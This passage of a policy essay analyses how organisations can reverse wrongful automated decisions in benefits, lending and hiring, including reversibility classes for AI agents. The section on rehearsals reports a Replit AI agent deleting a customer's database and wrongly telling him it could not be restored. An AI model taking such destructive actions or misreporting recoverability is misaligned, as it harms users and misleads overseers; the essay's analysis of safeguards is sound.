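Suppose the agency, like the bank, decides 2,000 cases a week and refuses 600, 60 of them wrongly, and the fault is found after 40 weeks. If every refusal takes effect four weeks after the decision, those from the last four weeks are still on hold. The agency can cancel 60 × 4 = 240 of the 2,400 wrong refusals before they do any harm, but the other 2,160 have already taken effect.

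If the agency finds the fault after *T* weeks, a hold of *h* weeks catches *h* ÷ *T* of the wrong decisions, as long as *h* is no greater than *T*. Here *h* is 4 and *T* is 40, so the hold catches 10%.

The hold also postpones the loss for everyone else. By the time the agency stops the software, the people wrongly refused have lost 60 × 36² ÷ 2 = 38,880 weeks of benefit, compared with 60 × 40² ÷ 2 = 48,000 without the hold. Finding the fault four weeks sooner would have the same effect on them. But the hold also delays the 540 correct refusals made each week, so the agency keeps paying people who no longer qualify.

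| Design | Wrong refusals that take effect | Weeks of benefit wrongly lost before the stop | Extra weeks paid to people correctly refused, over 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hold, fault found in week 40 | 2,400 | 48,000 | 0 |
| Four-week hold, found in week 40 | 2,160 | 38,880 | 86,400 |
| Twenty-week hold, found in week 40 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 432,000 |
| No hold, found in week 20 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 0 |
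| Four-week hold, found in week 4 | 0 | 0 | 86,400 |

At €100 a week, the four-week hold costs the agency €8.64 million in payments to people who no longer qualify. If the fault takes 40 weeks to find, the hold saves wrongly refused people €912,000 by the day the system is stopped. Holding approvals as well would delay all 77,600 correct decisions, including those for 56,000 people waiting for money they are entitled to.

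Detecting faults faster costs much less. Suppose staff re-decide 20 randomly chosen refusals by hand each week. If 2% of refusals are normally wrong, they should find one or two errors in four weeks. With this fault, 10% are wrong, so they should find about eight, and the chance of finding at least four is roughly 96%. At an hour per file, the four weeks of checks take 80 hours. The checks work only if the reviewers apply the law independently. Quality checks in Australia's employment department missed a fault for years because they were based on the same mistaken assumption as the software.

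A hold is most valuable when combined with a check like this, as the last row of the table shows. If the check takes four weeks and the hold lasts four weeks, nobody wrongly loses a payment. Objections can also give warning. If a fifth of the people wrongly refused object during the hold, the agency receives 12 complaints a week from people who have recently changed jobs, and someone should notice the pattern well before week 40. Even if nobody notices, correcting each of those complaints would raise the number of people spared from 240 to 672.

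If nobody checks decisions during a hold, the hold mostly postpones the harm. An agency with a limited budget should therefore pay for the weekly sample first, and use holds for decisions that are especially hard to undo, such as an eviction or a fraud finding.

### Records, links and expiry dates

The agency depends on its provenance records for the 2,160 people whose refusals have taken effect. The records do not reverse a refusal by themselves, but they make a replay possible. Under the output-commit rule, the software should be unable to send a decision until it has saved the record.

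The record should also link to *downstream recipients*, the organisations that received the decision. The agency could attach a reference number to each refusal it shares, and the council could store that number with its own decision on Ruth's tax discount. When the agency corrected the refusal, its software would send a notice with the same number, and the council's software would queue her case for a new decision.

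*Automated intrusion recovery for web applications*, a thesis that builds on Warp, does something similar for software. It extends repair to other applications that the original error affected, provided those applications take part. The council would likewise have to agree in advance to act on corrections, and no link can reach a spreadsheet that an employee has copied. The list of recipients is also sensitive, because it shows every organisation that has been told about Ruth's finances.

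Expiry dates limit the damage from links that fail. US credit reports already drop most negative entries after seven years. *Always-On Agents* describes how, in AI systems with long-term memory, an old record can override newer evidence because nothing marks it as out of date. An agency could make each score valid for only one decision and have each fraud flag expire after 12 months unless an employee renews it.

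Staff should need new evidence to renew a flag. The Dutch tax authority's supervision codes led to extra checks, which led to new suspicions. If staff could renew a flag by citing the checks and suspicions it had caused, it might never expire. Once a flag expires, staff should no longer be able to use it, but the agency should keep it as evidence. An expiry date does not undo decisions that staff made while the flag was valid.

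### Rehearsals and reserves

A reversal procedure that nobody has tried may not work. Vanlightly's blog post *Remediation* describes an AI agent on the programming service Replit that deleted a customer's database and then told him it could not be restored. The customer tried anyway and succeeded. In another case, an agent destroyed a user's files by moving them into a folder it had failed to create, and then could not repair the damage because it misunderstood what had happened. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need to come from people or systems separate from the one that failed.

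Brown and Patterson reduced this risk by replaying requests with the same code that handled them every day, so that bugs would show up before an emergency. A benefits agency could similarly correct errors through the procedure it uses when someone reports a new address or a pay rise. It could also rehearse once a year by picking 50 old refusals, pretending they were wrong, and timing how long staff take to recalculate each benefit, prepare the arrears and notify a test contact at the council.

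A rehearsal should include failures. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends designing each corrective step so that repeating it is harmless, because the correction may fail halfway. If the agency's computer crashes after paying half the arrears, running the programme again must not pay the same people twice. For errors the software cannot correct, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative procedure or having a person make the repair, which they call inelegant but practical.

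A rehearsal cannot show whether the agency will have the money to pay people who were wrongly refused. By the day of the stop, they have lost 48,000 weeks of benefit, worth €4.8 million. If the agency expects one such fault every ten years, it needs to set aside about €4.60 for each application it decides. With this reserve, it can pay people as soon as it finds them, without first asking for funds, and has one less reason to dispute their claims.

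The estimate could easily be too low, as Wells Fargo's first reserve of $8 million was. A missed benefit payment can also lead to late fees, debt or eviction. A large enough reserve can cover those losses, but it cannot return evicted people to their old homes.

### Undo for AI agents

These questions have become more pressing for developers of AI agents, which often act without a person approving each step. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state, which its operator can always restore, from the state of the world, which the operator can only partly restore. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group.

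*Can You Undo It?* proposes a more detailed scale of five *reversibility classes*. The last column adds examples from a benefits agency.

| Class | What recovery requires | Default rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Reading Ruth's file |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved state, when no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing a draft letter |
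| R2, compensable | A further action with a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Paying €100 a day late |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Locking Ruth out of her online account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act alone | Telling her landlord that the agency suspects fraud |

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they put 115 (57%) in R4. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original label, and 67 were higher. Part of the disagreement came from an unclear rule about whether someone outside might notice a change.

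They also applied the scale to 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. The whole advantage came from treating web browsing as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, the scale would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is only nine more requests in total than under the simpler rule, but people who receive that many may start approving them without looking. Because they tested the scale only on recorded runs, the results do not show that it prevents harm in practice.

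The scale does not work well for decisions about people. Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete it. An official decision is such a message, so nearly every refusal would be R4, whether it concerned a parking permit or a family's income. They also warn that reversibility is not the same as severity. An agency can repay a month of missed benefits in full, but the family may have gone hungry in the meantime.

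Their three conditions for exact restoration are more useful. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the person making the repair must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Ruth's agency could meet the first condition with good records and the third with a hold. The second is easy to overlook. An agency may have perfect records and still lack the legal power to reopen a final decision, so it should settle whether it has that power before launch.

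*Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works on agents and found that only 27 (6%) offered any form of rollback. None of the works from before 2025 did, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. The 27 include systems that only clean up a half-finished task. Systems that undo an outside effect, such as a payment, are the rarest. The survey found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after a record had gone wrong, or what it cost. It covers published research, so it does not show how many commercial products can undo their actions.

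Some of the newest designs apply the older ideas directly. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) keeps a log of an agent's actions and, when a task fails, runs the matching compensating actions from last to first instead of relying on the language model to work out a repair. The same principle applies to benefits, lending and hiring, where the organisation should write the reversal procedure in advance and not leave it to the staff or software that made the error.

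### Four measures of reversibility

An organisation that calls its decisions reversible should be able to show how far they can be reversed. The four measures below combine ideas from the computing methods and the cases in benefits, lending and hiring. They are not an established standard.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share traceable | Past decisions that staff can reconstruct and link to a reachable person, divided by all past decisions | If the agency deletes logs after 26 weeks, at most 65% in week 40 |
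| Time to reverse | Time from learning of the fault to restoring what the person lost | Australia's employment department took 11 months from its pause just to contact people |
| Share of recipients corrected | Recipients that confirm they have corrected their records, divided by all that received the wrong data | 50% if the agency told the council and a landlord, and only the council confirms |
| Loss remaining | Loss that reversal and compensation have not covered, divided by the original loss | 41% of the extra interest on Ruth's car loan if her bank refinances it but refunds nothing |

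The agency can estimate the first measure before any fault appears by picking 100 old decisions at random and trying to reconstruct each one. A rehearsal gives a rough figure for the second and third. The last is harder to estimate because it depends on what people do after a refusal and on losses that are difficult to price, such as Ruth's lost client.

Each measure can be misleading on its own. If the agency restores benefits within ten days to everyone it can trace, its average time looks excellent, even though more than a third of those affected may never hear from it. It should therefore report how long it took to help half of *all* the people affected, including an estimate of those it cannot find. A council that corrects Ruth's record without reconsidering her tax discount would count as a corrected recipient, so the agency should count new decisions separately.

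The right targets depend on what is at stake. A three-month delay may be tolerable for a €20 refund, but someone who has lost their rent support needs it back before their next rent payment is due. An agency could set the target for each type of decision by asking how long a typical person could manage without the money, and then rehearse until it can meet that deadline.

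## The case for and against requiring reversibility

An agency can rehearse its reversals and set aside a reserve, but few rules oblige it to. The EU's AI Act requires reversible outcomes only in real-world tests, and Canada's directive grades decisions by reversibility without demanding a way to reverse them. The argument for a stronger requirement has three premises:

1. Faults in decision-support systems often surface late.
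2. Stopping a system affects only what it would have done next.
3. Remedies that an organisation improvises afterwards are slow and incomplete.

Whoever authorises a system should have to show a working way to reverse its decisions. If there isn't one, they should face stronger checks before the system is used.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence for late discovery comes from individual cases. Many of the harmful algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied had run for months or years before the public learned of them. Well-known cases are not a fair sample, because the news rarely covers faults that staff catch within a week and can't cover faults that nobody catches. They show that late discovery happens repeatedly, but not how often. That may be enough to justify a safety rule, just as building codes require fire exits although most buildings never burn.

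The second premise follows almost entirely from the definition of a stop, except for systems that keep renewing their decisions. If software recalculates a benefit every week, for example, switching it off also ends the error in next week's payment.

Two US home-care cases are typical of the evidence for the third premise. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win back the original budgets. Johnson and colleagues report that Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people in a similar position, while hundreds of others received nothing. But improvised remedies can be quick. After protests in 2020, British exam boards withdrew the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. They could do this within days because the teachers had already made the assessments.

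The exam case points to a fourth, unstated premise: preparation makes a remedy faster and more complete. This is the least tested part of the argument. The benefits and lending cases are consistent with it, but there appears to be no study that compares similar organisations with and without a reversal plan.

### Who should pay for a reversal plan

Suppose an agency's new software has a 10% chance of hiding a serious fault. Without a reversal plan, the fault would leave applicants with €10 million in losses. With a plan, which costs €300,000, it would leave them with €3 million. A plan is worth its cost *c* if

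*c* < *p* × (*L* − *R*),

where *p* is the chance of a fault, *L* is the loss without a plan and *R* is the loss that remains with one. Here the right-hand side is 0.1 × €7 million = €700,000, so the plan is worth having.

But the agency pays the €300,000, while applicants bear most of the losses. An agency that considers only its own budget will skip the plan, which is the main reason to require one rather than recommend it. The agency also holds the records and chose to use the software, usually without giving applicants a say.

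Two classic results in economics support stronger checks on irreversible decisions. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, summarises both. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently as more information arrives has value. Dixit and Pindyck later generalised this to say that if such a choice can also wait, it should meet a higher standard than a positive expected benefit. This reasoning suits a fraud accusation, which can usually wait for another check, but it suits a first claim for benefits less well because the claimant needs the money now.

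### Prevention and carelessness

Critics can fairly ask why the agency should not spend the €300,000 on better testing, which could prevent the harm altogether. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that nobody can design an open-ended system to be right every time, so designers also have to ask which of its actions are irreversible. Fixed-rule benefits software is much simpler, and testers could in principle check every rule. Even so, the quality checks at Australia's employment department missed a fault because they relied on the same mistaken assumption that caused it.

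The formula shows how strong the objection is. In this example, the plan breaks even when the chance of a fault is about 4%. If testing reduced that chance to 2%, the plan would save applicants €140,000 on average, which is less than it costs, and the agency should choose a cheaper plan, perhaps one limited to keeping good records. Thorough testing can therefore justify a lighter plan, but it rarely justifies having no plan.

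A promise of reversal could also make people careless. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), which concerns teams of AI agents, calls this the "paradox of safe recovery". A developer who can easily undo mistakes has less reason to avoid them, especially if the failures harm someone else. Policies requiring human oversight raise a similar concern. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that they give governments false confidence in flawed algorithms and shift the blame from agency leaders to front-line staff.

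*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund from 2000, which found that safety measures lead people to take more risks in some settings but not in others. The effect depends on whether people can see the safety measure, how effective they think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they have. An official who wants to launch software early knows about the reversal plan, probably trusts it and may control the launch date, so it is reasonable to worry that the plan will encourage risk-taking. Most of this research concerns people who risk their own health, whereas the official is risking other people's money and so has even less reason for caution.

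In the example, applicants would be worse off with the plan only if carelessness raised the chance of a fault from 10% to more than 33%. But if a poor plan reduced the loss only to €8 million, a rise to 12.5% would cancel the benefit. The main danger is a plan that looks better than it is, so a regulator should give no credit for a plan the agency has not rehearsed.

The agency should also pay for reversals out of its own budget. Insurers face the same problem with careless customers, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists their methods, such as making the customer bear part of each loss, charging more for higher risks and monitoring behaviour. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* would lower an AI agent's reputation score whenever someone has to undo its mistake, but officials in an agency could then protect their record by reversing nothing. Aviation, which the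 paper also cites, offers a better model because its safety programmes record near misses so that people learn from them.

### Reliance, privacy and cost

A rule that reopened every faulty decision would hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as the firefighters in *Ricci* or Carlos, who has the job Dana might have gotten.

However, an organisation that can reverse a decision doesn't have to do so at an innocent person's expense. It can offer Dana the next vacancy or pay her. Refused applicants also have something at stake. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that people depend heavily on decisions about jobs, credit and housing and have few alternatives. A sensible rule would make reversals that benefit someone easy and require a hearing before any reversal that takes something away.

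Privacy is a harder problem, because reversing decisions requires records, and old records can harm the people in them, as the Dutch fraud register shows. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, calls for durable records of the assumptions and values behind an AI system's recommendations. These contain no personal data, so an agency could keep them indefinitely, along with its rules and software versions. Personal files need a time limit, which a regulator could base on how long similar faults have taken to surface. Some faults will still be found after the files are deleted, and a few people will lose their chance of a remedy, but keeping everyone's payslips for 20 years to prevent this would be hard to justify.

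Reversibility can also disadvantage people whose cases the agency decided correctly, because a four-week hold delays many correct decisions to catch a few wrong ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can be so burdensome that it undermines the reason for using an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests holding only the action that needs approval and continuing with everything that does not depend on it. Ruth's housing agency could hold the cut to her payments while it updates her address and answers her other questions. Records and rehearsals do not delay decisions, and a €300,000 plan costs about €3 for each of the 104,000 applications the agency handles in a year.

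### Harms that nobody can reverse

*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that emergency stops and rollbacks would work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions. An eviction or a missed course of medicine is similarly hard to undo. Better reversal plans do not solve this problem, so the argument for requiring reversibility also includes a call for stronger checks beforehand. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly finds that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

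This reply works only if someone classifies decisions honestly. An agency in a hurry could call every benefit refusal reversible because it can pay the money later. The rule should therefore classify decisions by what a typical person would lose in the time a reversal takes. If an agency needs three months to restore a payment and most tenants face eviction after two, it should treat the refusal as irreversible.

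### Appeals and contestability

Another approach to wrong decisions is *contestability*. Its supporters think people should be able to question decisions about them and get a proper answer. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as giving people enough information to demand that an institution revoke a decision. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people must know how to object, get a prompt and impartial review by someone with guaranteed access to the records, and have a way to obtain a remedy.

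An explanation alone is not enough to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* imagines a loan applicant who is told that her credit history was too short and her debts too high. She knows the lender's reasons but has no evidence to show whether they are correct. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) warns that without access to such evidence, the GDPR right to contest a decision could become meaningless.

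Huang and Grote suggest letting people run the model with a limited number of changes to their own data. If Ruth entered an earlier start date with the same monthly pay and her score changed sharply, she would have good reason to suspect that the bank had miscalculated her income. Without that option, explanations are a poor way to find errors in data or computation.

A successful appeal and a mass reversal need much the same preparation: saved records, someone with the power to replace the decision, and a way to correct any copies of it. Appeals also give people a hearing, but they rely on those people to notice the error, so they cannot replace the organisation's own search for wrong decisions.

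### Recourse

Computer scientists mostly use *recourse* to mean telling a refused applicant what to change to get a better result. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned an interview. They distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. Defenders of recourse value it because people can plan their lives only if they understand the rules institutions apply and know how to meet them.

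Recourse helps people whom reversal does not. Ruth's bank was right to refuse 21,600 of the 24,000 applicants it turned down, and deciding their cases again would lead to the same result. They would gain more from learning how to qualify. But the bank refused Ruth by mistake, and it might advise her to stay with her employer for another eight months. She would then have to change her plans because of the bank's mistake.

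The advice can also expire. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) notes that people may spend time and money following it and still be rejected, because the model or the competition has changed. The researchers trained a system to give advice that stays valid for a chosen period. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that current methods put the whole burden of keeping advice valid on individuals. It proposes that the institution choose, from several suitable models, one that keeps its earlier advice valid. This binds only the institution that commits to it, so another bank could still refuse the same person.

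Such a commitment is close to reversibility, because it holds an institution responsible for what its software told people. Ji goes further and objects that recourse usually takes the goal for granted. A student whom an AI system steered away from medicine may need a second chance at it rather than advice on succeeding at the course she took instead. Ji calls this "counterfactual reparation", which means repairing the alternatives a system closed off.

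### Liability and insurance

Supporters of liability would make whoever causes a loss pay for it and let them decide how to avoid it. In theory, this could make a reversibility requirement unnecessary. If every applicant received full damages, the agency would bear the €10 million loss itself and would pay €300,000 for a plan that saved it €700,000 on average. But if only a tenth of the losses led to successful claims, the plan would save the agency €70,000 on average, and the agency would not buy it.

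Few losses lead to claims. Xiao and colleagues found legal action in 17% of the AI incidents they examined, and describe lawsuits as slow, complex and easier for people with resources. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe how responsibility disperses when several companies contribute to a system, with the company using it blaming the supplier and the supplier blaming the way the company set it up. In Arkansas, the state paid the whole settlement and the algorithm's developer paid nothing. The European Commission proposed a directive to help claimants with evidence problems but withdrew it in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that no successor is planned.

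Liability can still compensate for losses that reversal cannot undo, such as Ruth's lost client. Insurance can also encourage reversibility. An insurer that expects to pay for wrong decisions could charge less to a bank that has rehearsed its reversal plan, or refuse to cover one that has not. This would work best where claims are common enough to matter to the insurer.

### Reparation

Reversal aims to put people in the position a correct decision would have left them in. Supporters of *algorithmic reparation* object that this position may itself result from injustice. *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021) rejects the usual aim of making algorithms treat everyone alike, and proposes using them to direct resources to groups that society has systematically deprived. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, a book on the same idea, Davis and Williams argue that repair and redress should replace fairness as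 the basis of algorithmic ethics.

Mortgages are the clearest example of a disparity that correcting a model's mistakes would not remove. *Beyond Fairness* (Lohia and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2019 median net wealth in the US was $184,000 for White people and $23,000 for Black people, and attributes the gap largely to decades of housing discrimination. Wealth affects who can get a mortgage, so even a perfectly accurate lending model would reproduce the gap. Instead of correcting the model, Lohia and colleagues estimated what it would cost to get refused Black applicants accepted for a standard mortgage.

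The philosopher Deborah Hellman calls it *compounding injustice* when a decision uses the effects of a past wrong as a reason to make someone worse off. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) applies her idea to a US healthcare algorithm that estimated patients' needs from past spending, although the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. If a hospital using the algorithm had found an arithmetic error in the spending figures and decided every case again, it would have reversed the mistakes the error caused but still given Black patients too little care.

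Reparation and reversal both address past harm and need records of it. But reparation does not require an identifiable wrongdoer, because its supporters think structural injustice rarely has one. Without a wrongdoer, it is hard to set limits on reparation. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) asks whether historical discrimination should have something like a statute of limitations, and suggests that one US legal standard would allow remedies for discrimination as far back as the evidence goes. Reparation also needs data on race and other protected characteristics, which the law may forbid an organisation to collect or use.

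A bank can correct an error in how its system treated income without settling what society owes for past discrimination, and the people it wrongly refused should not have to wait for that debate. But before it reconsiders 24,000 refusals, it should check whether the corrected rule disadvantages people because of an earlier wrong, so that it does not repeat the injustice in the new decisions.

### Three forms of requirement

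Lawmakers could require reversibility in several ways, each of which answers different objections.

| Requirement | What the organisation must do | Objections it meets | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish which effects it can reverse, how quickly and for how long | Reliance, privacy and cost, because it changes little | Carelessness and irreversible harm |
| Tested plan | Rehearse reversals before launch and regularly afterwards, and report the results | Carelessness, because an untested promise does not count | Privacy and some of the cost |
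| Limits on irreversible uses | Obtain an independent check before each such action, or leave it to people | Prevention and irreversible harm | Delay for people whose cases were correct |

Disclosure is the cheapest requirement, but also the easiest to satisfy without helping anyone. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their AI hiring tools, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, the law does not make them act on the findings. A bank could similarly disclose that it cannot reverse its loan refusals, then carry on as before.

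Rehearsing a reversal plan gives regulators results to check, such as how many of 50 test refusals staff reversed and how long it took. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that the AI Act requires people to be *able* to override a system, an ability that a regulator can verify no better than a client can. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends giving users a simple way to reverse what a system has done and documenting each intervention. Those records would show whether the plan also works in real cases.

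Requiring a person to sign off on irreversible uses is not enough, because that person may defer to the software. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were due to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The person who approves an irreversible action should therefore form a judgment before seeing what the software recommends.

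An agency does not need all three for every decision. Disclosure is probably enough for a parking permit. Refusing to renew Ruth's housing benefit calls for a tested plan, because she could fall behind on her rent within weeks. Someone independent should examine the evidence before the agency tells her landlord that it suspects her of fraud, because a later correction can't make the landlord forget the accusation.
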